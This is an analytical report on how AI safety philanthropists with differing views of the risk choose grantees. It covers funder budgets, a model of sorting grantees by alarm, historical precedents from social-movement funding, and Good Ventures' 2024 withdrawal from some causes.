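# How AI safety donors with different views of the risk choose different grantees

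## The funders, their budgets and what they disagree about

AI safety is research, policy work and public campaigning that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, with human extinction as the worst case. AI companies and universities do some of this work. Non-profits and independent researchers do much of the rest, and they depend on philanthropy, most of which comes from a few very rich people. These donors disagree with one another about how dangerous AI is, as do the people who ask them for money. An organization that thinks disaster is likely may therefore appeal to some donors and put off others, and its income may depend on which of them have the most to give.

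A grant is money given to a person or organization, called the grantee, for a charitable purpose, without repayment or a share of ownership in return. A donor adviser finds and vets grantees for donors. Longview Philanthropy, for example, mostly helps wealthy clients plan their giving and recommends grants, which the clients then pay for. A regranting fund gives budgets to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who decide how to spend the money. Manifund, an online platform where anyone can post a proposal, runs such a program. Its page *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total, or about $15,000 per grant.

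The person who pays for a grant often doesn't choose it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through a foundation called Good Ventures. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving, a funder and adviser that the couple co-founded and that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives on the advice of changing panels, through a process called the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). So "what the funder believes" can mean the beliefs of a donor, an adviser's employees or a temporary panel, and these may differ.

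### Who gives how much

The figures below come from the 1 November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many are guesses, and the last column gives the basis for each 2026 figure.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no public list of grants |
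| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its stated maximum, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100M | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Main round only; three smaller rounds pending |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communication to Manifund |
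| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11M | Projection from ten months of grants |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | unknown | about $10M | Estimate from a €50M pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Projection from ten months of donations |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | Mostly the old fund's remaining balance |

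Forecasts of this kind can be far off. When it called for applications, the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that its 2026 rounds would distribute between $20 million and $40 million in total, but the main round alone came to $64 million. Spending by the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the company behind ChatGPT, is even harder to estimate. The foundation announced in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published the list by November.

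The same dollar can also be counted in two rows. In 2025, Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now gives small grants itself. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which for years made small grants to individuals and new projects, closed in August 2026, when its parent organization, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. About $2 million of the LTFF's last money went into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which donors share evaluations and split the cost of grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives partly through Manifund, where its account shows $2.77 million for the first ten months of 2026, out of a Manifund total of $7.05 million. Manifund judges that such double counting does not much change the overall picture, which is right for the large rows but doubtful for the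 small ones.

Other published totals differ because they count different things. Coefficient Giving has at least three for 2025. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up two public lists of grants, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks more generally ($85 million). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a figure of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The total of more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving reported for that year covers every cause it supports, including global health and farm animals. Comparing one funder's broad total with another's narrow one is therefore misleading.

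Coefficient Giving reports its AI totals as money committed, so a record year's total pays for several years of work. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025. The public lists also lag behind. In November they still did not include its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million to a new alignment research organization called Resolution.

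### How the field came to lean on one funder

Worldwide spending on AI safety was estimated at only about $9 million in 2017 and $40 million in 2019, and Open Philanthropy was already the main source of grants. For a few months in 2022, it seemed to have a rival in the FTX Future Fund, which was financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The fund opened that February and gave AI safety projects about $30 million by August. It shut after FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and many grantees who had received money in its last months had to return it. Open Philanthropy remained, along with Tallinn and several smaller funds. The smaller funds were less independent than they looked. The LTFF, for example, got about 40 percent of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy.

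The collapse of FTX removed a competitor, but most of the present gap between Coefficient Giving and SFF, the next largest source of independent money, opened after 2023, when Coefficient Giving grew quickly and SFF did not. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, spent about $46 million on AI safety, narrowly defined, while SFF gave $33 million for all purposes. The ratio was less than two to one, though a broader count of Open Philanthropy's grants would raise it. SFF's giving then stayed roughly flat, at $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, while Coefficient Giving's rose from $168 million to $351 million.

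By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54 percent in 2026. Funding therefore looks set to become less concentrated, if the forecasts for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview hold up. But Coefficient Giving is no longer quite the same thing as Moskovitz and Tuna, since more than $200 million of the money it directed in 2025, across all causes, came from other donors. Moskovitz's money also now goes to funds that used to be separate from it. He is paying for $29 million of SFF's main round in 2026 and offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Tallinn's share of the SFF round, $34 million, is about what SFF gave in total the year before, so nearly all of SFF's growth comes from Moskovitz.

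FTX's collapse showed that many grantees relied on a single fortune in a single volatile industry, and AI safety funding may still have this weakness. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen (2026), suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI. If he is right, a crash in AI shares would hit both donors at once, however differently they think about AI risk.

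### What "alarm" means

How alarmed a person is about AI depends on their views of how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could come, and how hard it would be to prevent.

People quote the probability of disaster, often as a single percentage, but these percentages are hard to compare. One person means extinction, while another means any permanent loss of human control. Some are estimating the risk over the next decade, and others over all of the future. Some assume that governments will do nothing, while others include the chance that governments step in, which lowers the number without making the technology any safer.

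Funders have to consider timing as well as probability, because some projects can't finish before they are needed. A funder who expects the decisive events in three years has little reason to pay for a doctoral program. Coefficient Giving has been more open about timing than about the other parts of its view. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking writes that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years and that the people who took this prospect seriously look "increasingly correct", but is uncertain about such projections and describes most of the organization's work as worth doing even if AI takes much longer. One team there now plans specifically for an early arrival, while its other AI teams hedge across a range of dates, so the organization's grants don't all rest on a single expected date.

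Difficulty is how much it would take to prevent the catastrophe. The most optimistic view is that ordinary engineering care, with some testing and regulation, will probably be enough. The most pessimistic is that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers, and nobody will learn in time. Two people may both put the risk at 20 percent for different reasons, one because they think AI is close but the problem is fairly tractable, the other because they think AI is distant but the problem is nearly hopeless.

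A remedy, meaning what a person wants done, is separate from all three parts. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20 percent. That year Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent. Bengio signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Amodei was running a company that trained such systems, arguing that cautious developers ought to be at the frontier. Although the two men's probabilities were about the same, a donor persuaded by Bengio's remedy might pay for campaigns and treaties, while one persuaded by Amodei's might pay for safety research on the newest models.

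Donors who are close to despair can split in the same way. Two donors might both put the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent. One thinks the technical problem cannot be solved in time, and so pays for pause advocacy, campaigning for governments to halt or sharply slow the development of more powerful AI. The other thinks governments will never agree to a halt, and funds technical research that is unlikely to succeed because no other option seems to be left. Each would consider the other's grants almost wasted. Some pessimists hold a third view, that humanity needs time and more intelligent people, and that money should go to research on raising human intelligence.

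The large funders' published priorities are mostly remedies. According to Manifund, Tallinn's include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, but also AI for healthcare and AI that assists human intelligence. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Astralis, which has British and Swedish arms, funds safety and governance work in Europe and Asia, including China. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports academic research on safety, but the larger part of its AI program goes to beneficial uses and to making AI more capable. That combination would be odd in a funder that thought catastrophe both near and likely. The other funders could hold the same priorities whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent or 50. It is therefore unreliable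 to infer how worried a funder is from the causes it supports, or how worried a grantee is from its demands.

### Three ways alarm could matter

Applicants who sound alarmed about AI might have an advantage with every funder, since all of them take the danger seriously to some degree and a grantee who makes it vivid may seem to offer more for the money. Alarm might instead be a handicap with every funder, if even worried donors prefer grantees who sound measured to officials and journalists, or who promise results that do not depend on the worst case. If it helps with some funders and hurts with others, we would expect grantees to get their money mainly from donors whose view of the risk is similar to their own. Alarm might also make no difference, if funders choose on competence, personal trust or the proposed remedy.

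Sorting applicants by their view of the risk would leave the more alarmed ones with much less money to apply for. An applicant who lost favor at Coefficient Giving for being too alarmed and gained it at SFF for the same reason would have moved from a funder with $409 million to give in 2025 to one with $35 million. This would affect large organizations more than small ones. SFF's average recommendation that year was about $390,000, which can keep a small group going. The average grant on Coefficient Giving's lists was close to $1.8 million, and an organization that needs several grants of that size has very few other funders to approach.

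## How sorting would work and what would reveal it

If funders choose grantees whose level of alarm about AI matches their own, an organization's income depends on the budgets of the funders who share its view and on how many other applicants share that view. A small model shows how these two factors combine.

### A model with two funders

Put everyone's level of alarm on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means thinking that an AI catastrophe is hardly worth planning for, and 10 means thinking that one is close and almost certain. This squeezes probability, timing and difficulty into one number, which loses detail but keeps the arithmetic short. Each funder has a budget and a preferred level of alarm, and each grantee has a level of its own. The chance of a grant is 90 percent when the two levels match, and it falls by 20 percentage points for every point of difference until it reaches zero:

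chance of a grant = 0.9 − 0.2 × (difference between the grantee's level and the funder's)

Each funder spends its whole budget and splits it equally among the grantees it accepts.

This example uses invented numbers. A large moderate funder has $80 million and prefers level 4. A small alarmed funder has $20 million and prefers level 8. Eighty organizations apply to both, 40 moderate (level 4) and 40 alarmed (level 8). The large funder accepts 36 moderate organizations and 4 alarmed ones, and gives each $2 million. The small funder accepts 4 moderate organizations and 36 alarmed ones, and gives each $500,000.

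If the two funders decide independently, every organization has a 91 percent chance of at least one grant, whatever its level of alarm. But the average moderate organization receives $1.85 million and the average alarmed one $650,000, because the funder sympathetic to alarmed organizations has a quarter as much money as the other.

The result changes if fewer alarmed organizations compete for the small funder's money. The table keeps both funders and the total of 80 applicants the same.

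| Moderate applicants | Alarmed applicants | Average income, moderate | Average income, alarmed | Share of all money going to moderates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | $1.85M | $0.65M | 74% |
| 70 | 10 | $1.25M | $1.25M | 88% |
| 76 | 4 | $1.23M | $1.72M | 93% |

When only ten applicants are alarmed, they get as much money on average as moderate applicants, and when only four are, they get more. The moderates' share of the total still rises with each row of the table, because there are more of them. So the few alarmed groups in a field may do well even if moderate groups get nearly all the money.

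The number of groups at each level probably depends partly on money. Minkoff (1995), who studied the founding of national African American organizations between 1955 and 1985, found that outside funding and levels of protest both played a significant role. If moderate groups earn almost three times as much as alarmed ones, as in the table's top row, founders have a reason to start moderate groups, and some alarmed groups will close. The field could then drift toward 70 moderate groups and 10 alarmed ones. Anyone comparing incomes at that point would find no penalty for alarm, even though neither funder had changed its preferences.

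Alarmed groups could also soften their position. In the example with 40 groups of each kind, one that moved from level 8 to level 6 would raise its expected income from $650,000 to about $1.2 million. But its chance of getting any grant would fall from 91 to 75 percent, because it would be a poor match for both funders. A group that wants to grow therefore has a reason to move, but one that can live on a single small grant does better to stay at level 8.

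The least realistic assumption is that funders always spend all their money. A funder that finds few suitable applicants may keep its money or help start new organizations. Some funders may also have no preferred level of worry, as long as grantees take the danger seriously.

### The regression test

Average incomes cannot settle whether funders sort by alarm, because they mix a funder's preferences with the number of competitors. The test has to look at decisions. A regression is a statistical method for estimating how an outcome changes with one factor while others stay fixed. For each funder separately, it would take this form:

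grant decision = constant + b × alarm + q × quality + t × type of work + error

The decision is 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal. The coefficient b is the change in the chance of a grant for each extra point of alarm, among applicants of equal quality who do the same type of work. In the example, b is −0.2 for the large funder and +0.2 for the small one. There is sorting if b is positive for some funders and negative for others. If b has the same sign for every funder, alarm either helps applicants with all of them or hurts applicants with all of them. If b is close to zero for every funder, alarm makes little difference.

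Sorting here means that alarm about AI risk raises an applicant's chance at one funder and lowers it at another. This standard is demanding, but a weaker one would mislead. Suppose each point of alarm lowers an applicant's chance by 20 percentage points at one funder and by 2 at another. Alarmed groups would get most of their grants from the second funder, and the published lists would look sorted, even though both funders penalize alarm.

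A straight line can also miss a strong preference. If a funder prefers level 6 and gives applicants at levels 4 and 8 the same 50 percent chance, b comes out as zero even though the funder cares a great deal about alarm. Replacing alarm with the distance between the applicant's level and the funder's would solve this, but that requires estimating the funder's level, and published priorities are a poor guide to it. Grant size needs a separate regression because a funder might accept alarmed and moderate groups equally often but give one kind much more money.

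A modest preference could also easily go unnoticed in a single round because the numbers are small. Suppose a funder considers 50 moderate and 50 alarmed applicants and accepts about half. The standard error on the gap between the two groups' success rates, a measure of how far chance alone might move it, would be 10 percentage points, so only a gap of about 20 points would stand out clearly. Even SFF, one of the more prolific funders, recommended only 115 grants in its 2026 main round, by Manifund's count.

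Funders disagree partly about what counts as quality. A funder that thinks time is short will give a lower score to a slow research program, however good the researchers are. If the quality scores come from the funder's own staff, they already include some of the effect of the funder's alarm, and controlling for them removes that part of the effect. Outside measures, such as whether a group finished its earlier projects, would be safer.

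Type of work raises a similar problem, because how alarmed a group is about AI influences the work it chooses. A regression that controls for type of work compares groups doing the same work. Without that control, the estimate also includes any effect alarm has on funding by changing which work a group does. A founder might care more about the second estimate, but only the first isolates a funder's response to alarm.

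### What shared grantees would show

Two funders' grant lists are much easier to get than their decisions, so one could look at the overlap, meaning the grantees that both support. The possibilities predict different overlaps. The table again uses 40 moderate and 40 alarmed applicants, with each funder making 40 grants and deciding independently.

| Effect of alarm | Grantees shared by both funders | Who they are |
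|---|---|---|
| An advantage with both | About 33 | Nearly all alarmed |
| A handicap with both | About 33 | Nearly all moderate |
| Sorting | About 7 | Half alarmed, half moderate |
| No difference | 20 | Half alarmed, half moderate |

Agreement about quality can also produce a large overlap. If both funders ignore how alarmed applicants are and accept 90 percent of the better half and 10 percent of the rest, they will again share about 33 grantees, but this time some will be alarmed and some moderate. Real funders probably agree about quality to some extent, which could hide sorting by pushing the overlap back up.

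A small overlap is just as ambiguous. A funder may pass over an organization because another donor has already met its needs, or because the funder only supports work in a certain country. Two funders with identical views of the risk could divide the field between them and share almost no grantees. So the number of shared grantees is weak evidence by itself. It is more useful to know whether the shared grantees are more or less alarmed about the risk than those with only one of the two funders, and whether the same pattern appears among groups doing similar work.

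### What can mislead

Funders publish their grants but rarely their rejections. In the example, the large funder has 36 moderate grantees and 4 alarmed ones because it strongly prefers moderates. A funder with no preference would end up with the same numbers if 72 moderate and 8 alarmed groups applied and it accepted half of each. Nobody can tell these funders apart without seeing the rejected applications.

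Some funders have few applications to examine. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research, that Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals and that Astralis takes no unsolicited requests. Much of the choosing at such funders happens when staff decide whom to approach, and there is no record of a refusal for organizations they never contact.

Even complete application files would not be enough, because groups avoid funders they expect to refuse them. Suppose that only 5 of the 40 alarmed organizations apply to the large funder, all encouraged by its staff, and 3 succeed. The files would show a 60 percent success rate, when the average alarmed group would have had a 10 percent chance, so the penalty would look far smaller than it is. A funder's grants can also suggest a penalty that doesn't exist. If alarmed groups wrongly believe that the funder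 dislikes them, they don't apply, and the grants go to moderates.

Grantees may also change after they get the money. Megan Ming Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, attributes a major change in the agenda of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), from racial violence to education, to the influence of its biggest funder, the Garland Fund. Francis calls this "movement capture". A researcher who compared the fund and the NAACP only after the change would find that their priorities matched, and might wrongly conclude that the fund had picked the NAACP for its interest in education. To separate selection from influence, a study of AI safety funding would have to measure how alarmed each group was about AI risk before its first grant. Even then, the study would be relying on public statements, which the group may already have written with a funder in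 mind.

Then there are the traits that tend to accompany alarm. Any of these confounders could produce a coefficient that looks like a response to alarm:

- **Community ties.** Many of the most worried people in AI safety know one another through the rationalist community, a network that grew up around online writing about reasoning and AI. If a funder's advisers belong to it, alarmed applicants may do well because the advisers know and trust them. The same ties could win alarmed groups grants from a moderate funder and so hide a penalty.
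- **Political associations.** A donor may refuse a group because of its allies or its audience. If those allies are more common among alarmed groups, or among moderate ones, the refusals will look like a judgment about risk.
- **Demands for a halt.** Alarmed groups are more likely to engage in pause advocacy, and a funder may reject the campaign while sharing the fear behind it. Another may like the campaign for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as protecting jobs.
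- **Age and location.** New groups have shorter records, and groups far from a funder's offices meet its staff less often. Either could matter if alarmed groups are younger or cluster in particular cities.

Personal connections, politics and proposals are hard to separate as reasons for a funding decision because they occur together. *Elitism, Pluralism, or Resource Dependency*, a study of environmental giving by Californian foundations, reports common complaints that such funders give to environmentalists they already know and favor political centrists whose solutions industry can support. A group turned down by one of these foundations could blame its lack of connections, its politics or its proposals, and the grant list would not show which was the reason.

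The most informative cases are therefore people who have some of these traits but not others. We would learn more from a pessimist who opposes a halt, an alarmed researcher with no friends in the field, or a well-connected moderate than from another alarmed campaigner from the usual circle. It would also help to have several evaluators judge the same application separately. Because its quality, politics and connections would be the same for all of them, any disagreement would have to come from the evaluators themselves, although it might be about something other than alarm.

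### Evidence from older movements

Sociologists have studied a similar question in other movements, asking how radical groups affect funding for moderate ones. The best-known study, Herbert Haines's 1984 work on US civil rights funding, compared the income of Black organizations over time with the rise of militancy. Funding rose between 1950 and 1970 for the movement as a whole and for the moderates in particular, according to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' funding, which he called a positive radical flank effect. A negative effect would have been a backlash in which donors stopped funding the moderates as well.

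Haines extended this work in a 1988 book, which Morgan (1990) reviewed in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*. The book ranks seven organizations from moderate to radical, beginning with the National Urban League and the NAACP and ending with the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). It tracks their income from outside sources, including individuals, churches, unions, foundations and government. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957 on, while that of CORE and SNCC generally fell after 1965.

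The evidence has serious gaps. Morgan points out that 46 percent of the income data was estimated or missing, and that it was unclear how Haines chose the seven groups. They do not include the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, though Haines credits both with making moderates more acceptable. Donors in the 1960s were also reacting to televised violence against protesters, new civil rights laws and changing white opinion, so militants are not the only possible explanation for the timing. The figures are consistent with a radical flank effect, but they cannot show how much of the increase the radicals caused without a similar movement that lacked a radical wing for comparison.

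An experiment can get closer to the cause. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* describes an online experiment on firms facing two activists, one confrontational and one cooperative. The more harm the confrontational activist could do, the more the firms offered to work with the cooperative one. This supports Haines's mechanism, but the firms were potential targets trying to protect themselves, whereas a donor to AI safety has little to fear from a group campaigning for a pause. The parallel would be closer for AI companies, which such a campaign could hurt.

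If a flank effect did exist in AI safety, it would change the funders' budgets in the model rather than their preferences. Suppose the presence of 40 alarmed groups led the large funder to give $88 million instead of $80 million. Most of the extra money would go to moderate groups, which would gain an average of $180,000 each, while the alarmed groups would gain an average of $20,000.

Haines's radicals also differ from this report's alarmed grantees, because *Radical Flank Effects* defines radicalism by how legitimate outside audiences consider a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics. By this standard, a researcher who thinks extinction is nearly certain but publishes technical papers would count as moderate, and a more optimistic campaigner who blocks the entrance to an AI laboratory would count as radical. Haines's findings are therefore better evidence of how donors might treat pause advocacy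 than of how they might treat pessimism.

The Ford Foundation more closely matches the large moderate funder in the model. At mid-century its assets were four times those of the next-largest foundation. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Big Philanthropy and Social Justice*, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 percent of Ford's domestic program spending in 1965 to 40 percent in 1970. Ford gave the Urban League far more than any other civil rights group. CORE and Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference each got one grant, and SNCC got none.

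Ford's criteria for choosing grantees are unclear. One of its officers attended a training conference that Ford paid for and King's organization ran, and complained of "extraordinarily poor planning". That could be a fair judgment of quality or a professional's distaste for a protest movement, and Ford's staff may not have known which. According to an internal paper from 1967, Ford's grants to the two militant groups were meant to help them develop "rational, goal-oriented programs of constructive action", so the grants don't show that Ford approved of militancy. A moderate AI safety funder might likewise give a grant to an alarmed group to try to make it less alarmed.

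Ford also had reasons for caution unrelated to its beliefs. CORE used some of its $475,000 grant to register voters in Black neighborhoods of Cleveland, which elected a Black mayor that year. Critics accused Ford of swaying the result, and in 1969 Congress questioned the foundation's president about the grant. To avoid this kind of scrutiny, a funder with a public reputation to protect may turn down people it agrees with.

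Not every funder behaved as Ford did. In a 1986 study, also summarized in *Organizational Issues*, Jenkins and Eckert combined newspaper reports of protests with funding records and found that the protests came before the money. Most funding favored moderate organizations, but some went to known militants, apparently from donors who wanted to support them rather than make them more moderate. Sorting would look roughly like this, with a few sympathetic donors funding some groups while most of the money goes to others.

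The nearest precedent for the regression test is *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues, 2017), which combined records of foundation grants from 1961 to 2000 with a comprehensive inventory of the environmental organizations operating in those years. The inventory includes groups that received nothing, which partly makes up for the missing records of rejections. Foundations favored older groups, groups on the northeastern seaboard, groups that avoided protest, and groups that talked about the environment in conservative, mainstream ways. More than half of the grants went to the top 20 recipients.

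This study treats a group's outlook and its tactics as separate traits. A study of AI safety groups would likewise have to separate how alarmed a group is from whether it advocates a pause. It could start with a similar inventory of AI safety organizations, including those that never won a grant. But Jenkins and colleagues describe foundation giving as a whole, and an average across foundations can hide a minority that preferred the groups the others avoided. To find sorting in AI safety, researchers would have to make the same comparison for each funder separately.

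## Coefficient Giving: selection by the largest funder

Coefficient Giving's employees recommend grants but don't make the final decision. In 2024 Good Ventures, its main source of money, ruled out some of the work the staff had been recommending, and the public argument that followed is the best evidence of what this funder penalizes.

### How a grant gets made

Most of Coefficient Giving's grantees do not apply for funding. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, an employee called a grant investigator usually chooses a person or organization, arranges a conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they like the idea, the investigator spends one to three months examining it, or four to six if the grant is complex. This typically takes about 20 hours of the potential grantee's time. The investigator then makes a fuller case to a manager and senior leaders, who decide whether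 to recommend the grant. Some senior staff also have a small budget for grants that skip these steps, and teams occasionally publish an open call for proposals.

The recommendation then goes to the funder, which may be Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's own charity, or a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor directs gifts to charities). More than 99.5 percent of the grants that senior staff approved have been funded, and most of the exceptions fell through because the grantee asked for a change.

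That figure makes the staff look more independent than they are. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grantmakers, and Moskovitz is a board member. Investigators have little reason to spend months on a kind of work they know Good Ventures won't fund, so the couple's preferences can rule out a grant long before staff would recommend it. The couple's involvement has also varied. In the early days, staff got approval by emailing Tuna. They later decided much more on their own, but in early 2024 Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote that the couple had become more involved again and that some decisions would now reflect their views.

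Other donors are more selective than Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz had always meant Coefficient Giving's research for other donors too. Berger (2025) explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that serving those donors became a much bigger part of the work in 2024, when Good Ventures was approaching its founders' planned level of spending. One private donor goes through the AI safety recommendations grant by grant, according to Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios*. In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the AI governance and policy team, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that his organization advised more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures on catastrophic risks. These donors decline most of the recommendations they receive. An organization that falls outside Good Ventures' limits can therefore convince Coefficient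 Giving's staff and still get no money.

Many refusals result from a shortage of grantmakers rather than from anyone's beliefs about AI. A grantmaker who left the governance team in early 2026 estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full time, and recalled plausible proposals that the team rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes the same shortage, reporting that dozens of philanthropists hope to give tens of billions of dollars but have very few advisers to help them. The governance team has paused its open call, partly so that its staff can spend more time looking for grantees. The pause probably makes it harder for groups the staff don't already know to be considered.

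### Faster decisions and Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving has grown partly by loosening its procedures. Its giving for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The increase followed a detailed call for research proposals, for which the technical team changed how it approved grants. In the same letter, published in March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time starting organizations that could absorb more money later. Giving rose anyway, and within the year Coefficient Giving made more than half of all the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks.

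Coefficient Giving reports that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Staff approved an initial $10 million for Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first talking to him. With fewer people signing off, each investigator's own view of the risk counts for more. If two investigators have very different levels of alarm, a proposal's success could depend on which of them reviews it.

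Coefficient Giving also wants to create new grantees. Its *Project Tailwind* is a public call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. To find them, it is recruiting talent scouts, paying for successful referrals, approaching candidates directly and holding pitch days with other organizations. In the call, it warns that the world is not ready and that this may be the most important problem of our time. But it models the initiatives it wants on ordinary safety institutions in other industries, such as aviation accident investigators, medical trial regulators and financial auditors. Someone who shares the alarm but thinks that no auditor or regulator could make superhuman AI safe might struggle to write a proposal that fits.

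Coefficient Giving has no single level of concern about AI that grantees would have to share, and no single theory of how to make AI go well. Berger spent most of his time at the organization on global health, and at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He now writes that people who expected powerful AI soon have made much more accurate predictions than he did. According to lukeprog, the organization has funded hundreds of people who reject fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe.

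### The 2024 exit

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and would not enter new ones for the time being. The cuts came to less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one area. It explained that rapid expansion had overextended its leaders, who wanted to concentrate on strategies they were more convinced by and had time to engage with. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work and probably left significant opportunities unfunded. It also said that it had made the decision itself, rather than leaving it to Coefficient Giving's staff. *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger 2024) relayed the news to the effective altruism movement, which seeks the most effective ways of doing good and had supplied many of the ideas and people behind these grants.

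The sums were small for Good Ventures, which funded $575 million of grants on Coefficient Giving's recommendation in 2023. Five percent of that total would be about $29 million a year across all causes.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of what it had dropped. Grantees and other observers pieced one together:

- the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates, including farmed shrimp
- research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally
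- much of the rationalist community's own work, such as summer programs for talented students and community building in the Czech Republic
- some policy work on the political right

Rethink Priorities, a research group that had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals, was among those affected. Another foundation agreed to support its insect work through 2026, but its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

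The percentages understate the effect, because the exit applied to whole organizations as well as to projects. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates LessWrong, the rationalists' main website. He said several Coefficient Giving employees had confirmed to him that a group working in one of the dropped areas generally couldn't get money for anything else, unless its work in that area was a very small part of what it did. He called this a blacklist. Moskovitz did not adopt the word, but he agreed that he had needed "broad strokes" to get rid of the areas causing him trouble. So a group could lose money because of its other work, even if Good Ventures liked its AI safety work. Moskovitz also accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect on what people felt free to do, though he had not intended one.

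Habryka predicted that employees would report in a survey that this left them unable to make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Habryka also called the change "huge". Berger agreed with "non-trivial", but thought "huge" was a judgment call.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered critics online for several days. He has since deleted his account, and his comments now appear without a name, but other participants replied to him by name and quoted several of the comments as his.

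He talked most about limited energy. Money was less scarce for him than "energy, attention, stress, political influence", and every area he funded used up some of these. He accepted this where he had conviction. For example, his political giving in the United States made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it. He had long considered whether to fund insect welfare ahead of chickens, cows and pigs, and nobody had yet convinced him to. He decided to cut the areas where his conviction was lowest and the potential for trouble highest.

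Moskovitz also felt responsible for the effects of his funding, even indirect ones. In San Francisco, critics blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but in 2019 Good Ventures had made a grant, for unrelated work, to a group that backed Boudin in later years. When someone suggested giving a large sum to an independent regranting organization, Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed this himself, and that his team had told him critics would still hold Good Ventures responsible. He also didn't want to discover that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed.

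Many readers concluded that he was protecting his reputation, partly because he had agreed with Habryka's guess that the couple cared about things that hurt their public image or were "weird" in harmful ways. He later withdrew the agreement because people had heard only the part about image. He argued that "PR risk" was too narrow a description. He thought research on digital minds might lead the public to believe that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on people, when that was only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe. This misunderstanding would hurt everyone working on the problem. He still thought the research was worthwhile and hoped someone else would pay for it.

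Moskovitz's deeper disagreement with the rationalists was over decoupling, which they value and which means judging an idea apart from its holder's other opinions. He thought that in practice this had become a "purity test" that brought in people with fringe opinions as long as they had been right about one unpopular thing. Participants connected this with Manifest, a forecasting conference whose guests included people whose views on race many found repugnant. He wrote that if the rationalists wanted to act as they saw fit, they should look for funders who sincerely believed in their approach. He no longer wanted to be responsible for that community, even if funding it seemed likely to do more good than harm.

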